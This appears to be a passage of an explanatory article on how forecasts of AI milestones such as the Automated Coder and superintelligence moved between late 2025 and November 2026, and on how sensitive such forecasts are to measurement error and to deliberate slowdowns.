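The December 2025 model gave dates about four years later than the project's earlier model did. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) reports its central estimates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Isshiki attributes the later dates to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, which the new model took into account.

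In February 2026, *AI 2027*'s authors compared their forecast with events and found that progress had run at about two thirds of the expected pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). At that pace, the progress expected in the 32 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take 48 months, until spring 2029. Observer gives the authors' revised forecast as 2029 to 2032 for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

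The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In its first quarterly update, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. A mid-year update changed little. After METR's assessment, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reported that all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only even odds of its arrival before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

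These forecasts concern different milestones, and some come from models while others are one person's judgement, so the changes are not all comparable. Still, in less than a year the expected date for automating coding moved from 2031 to before the end of 2027, assuming that AI that can replace the best researchers can also code. A user who had planned around the December estimate would have lost more than three years of preparation time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes similar reversals among many other experts.

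Forecasters should respond to new evidence such as METR's, even if that means revising often. But a model with feedback turns small changes in measured speed into large changes in the forecast date, so it also magnifies measurement error. The November revision relied mainly on an estimate for one company, based on about a year of data. Under other assumptions, that estimate could have been 1.1 or 2.9. Mowshowitz, who himself expects very fast progress, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

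More cautious forecasts were no more accurate. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Forecasters can so far check only intermediate steps like these, because none of the dates for the main milestones has arrived. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred, but Mowshowitz judges that the acceleration METR found is several months ahead of the scenario.

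The November forecast also applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do that. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it, according to The Indian Express. If forecasts of rapid progress persuade companies or governments to slow down, that will help make the forecasts wrong. Anyone using them to decide whether to slow down also needs a forecast of what would happen if companies did.
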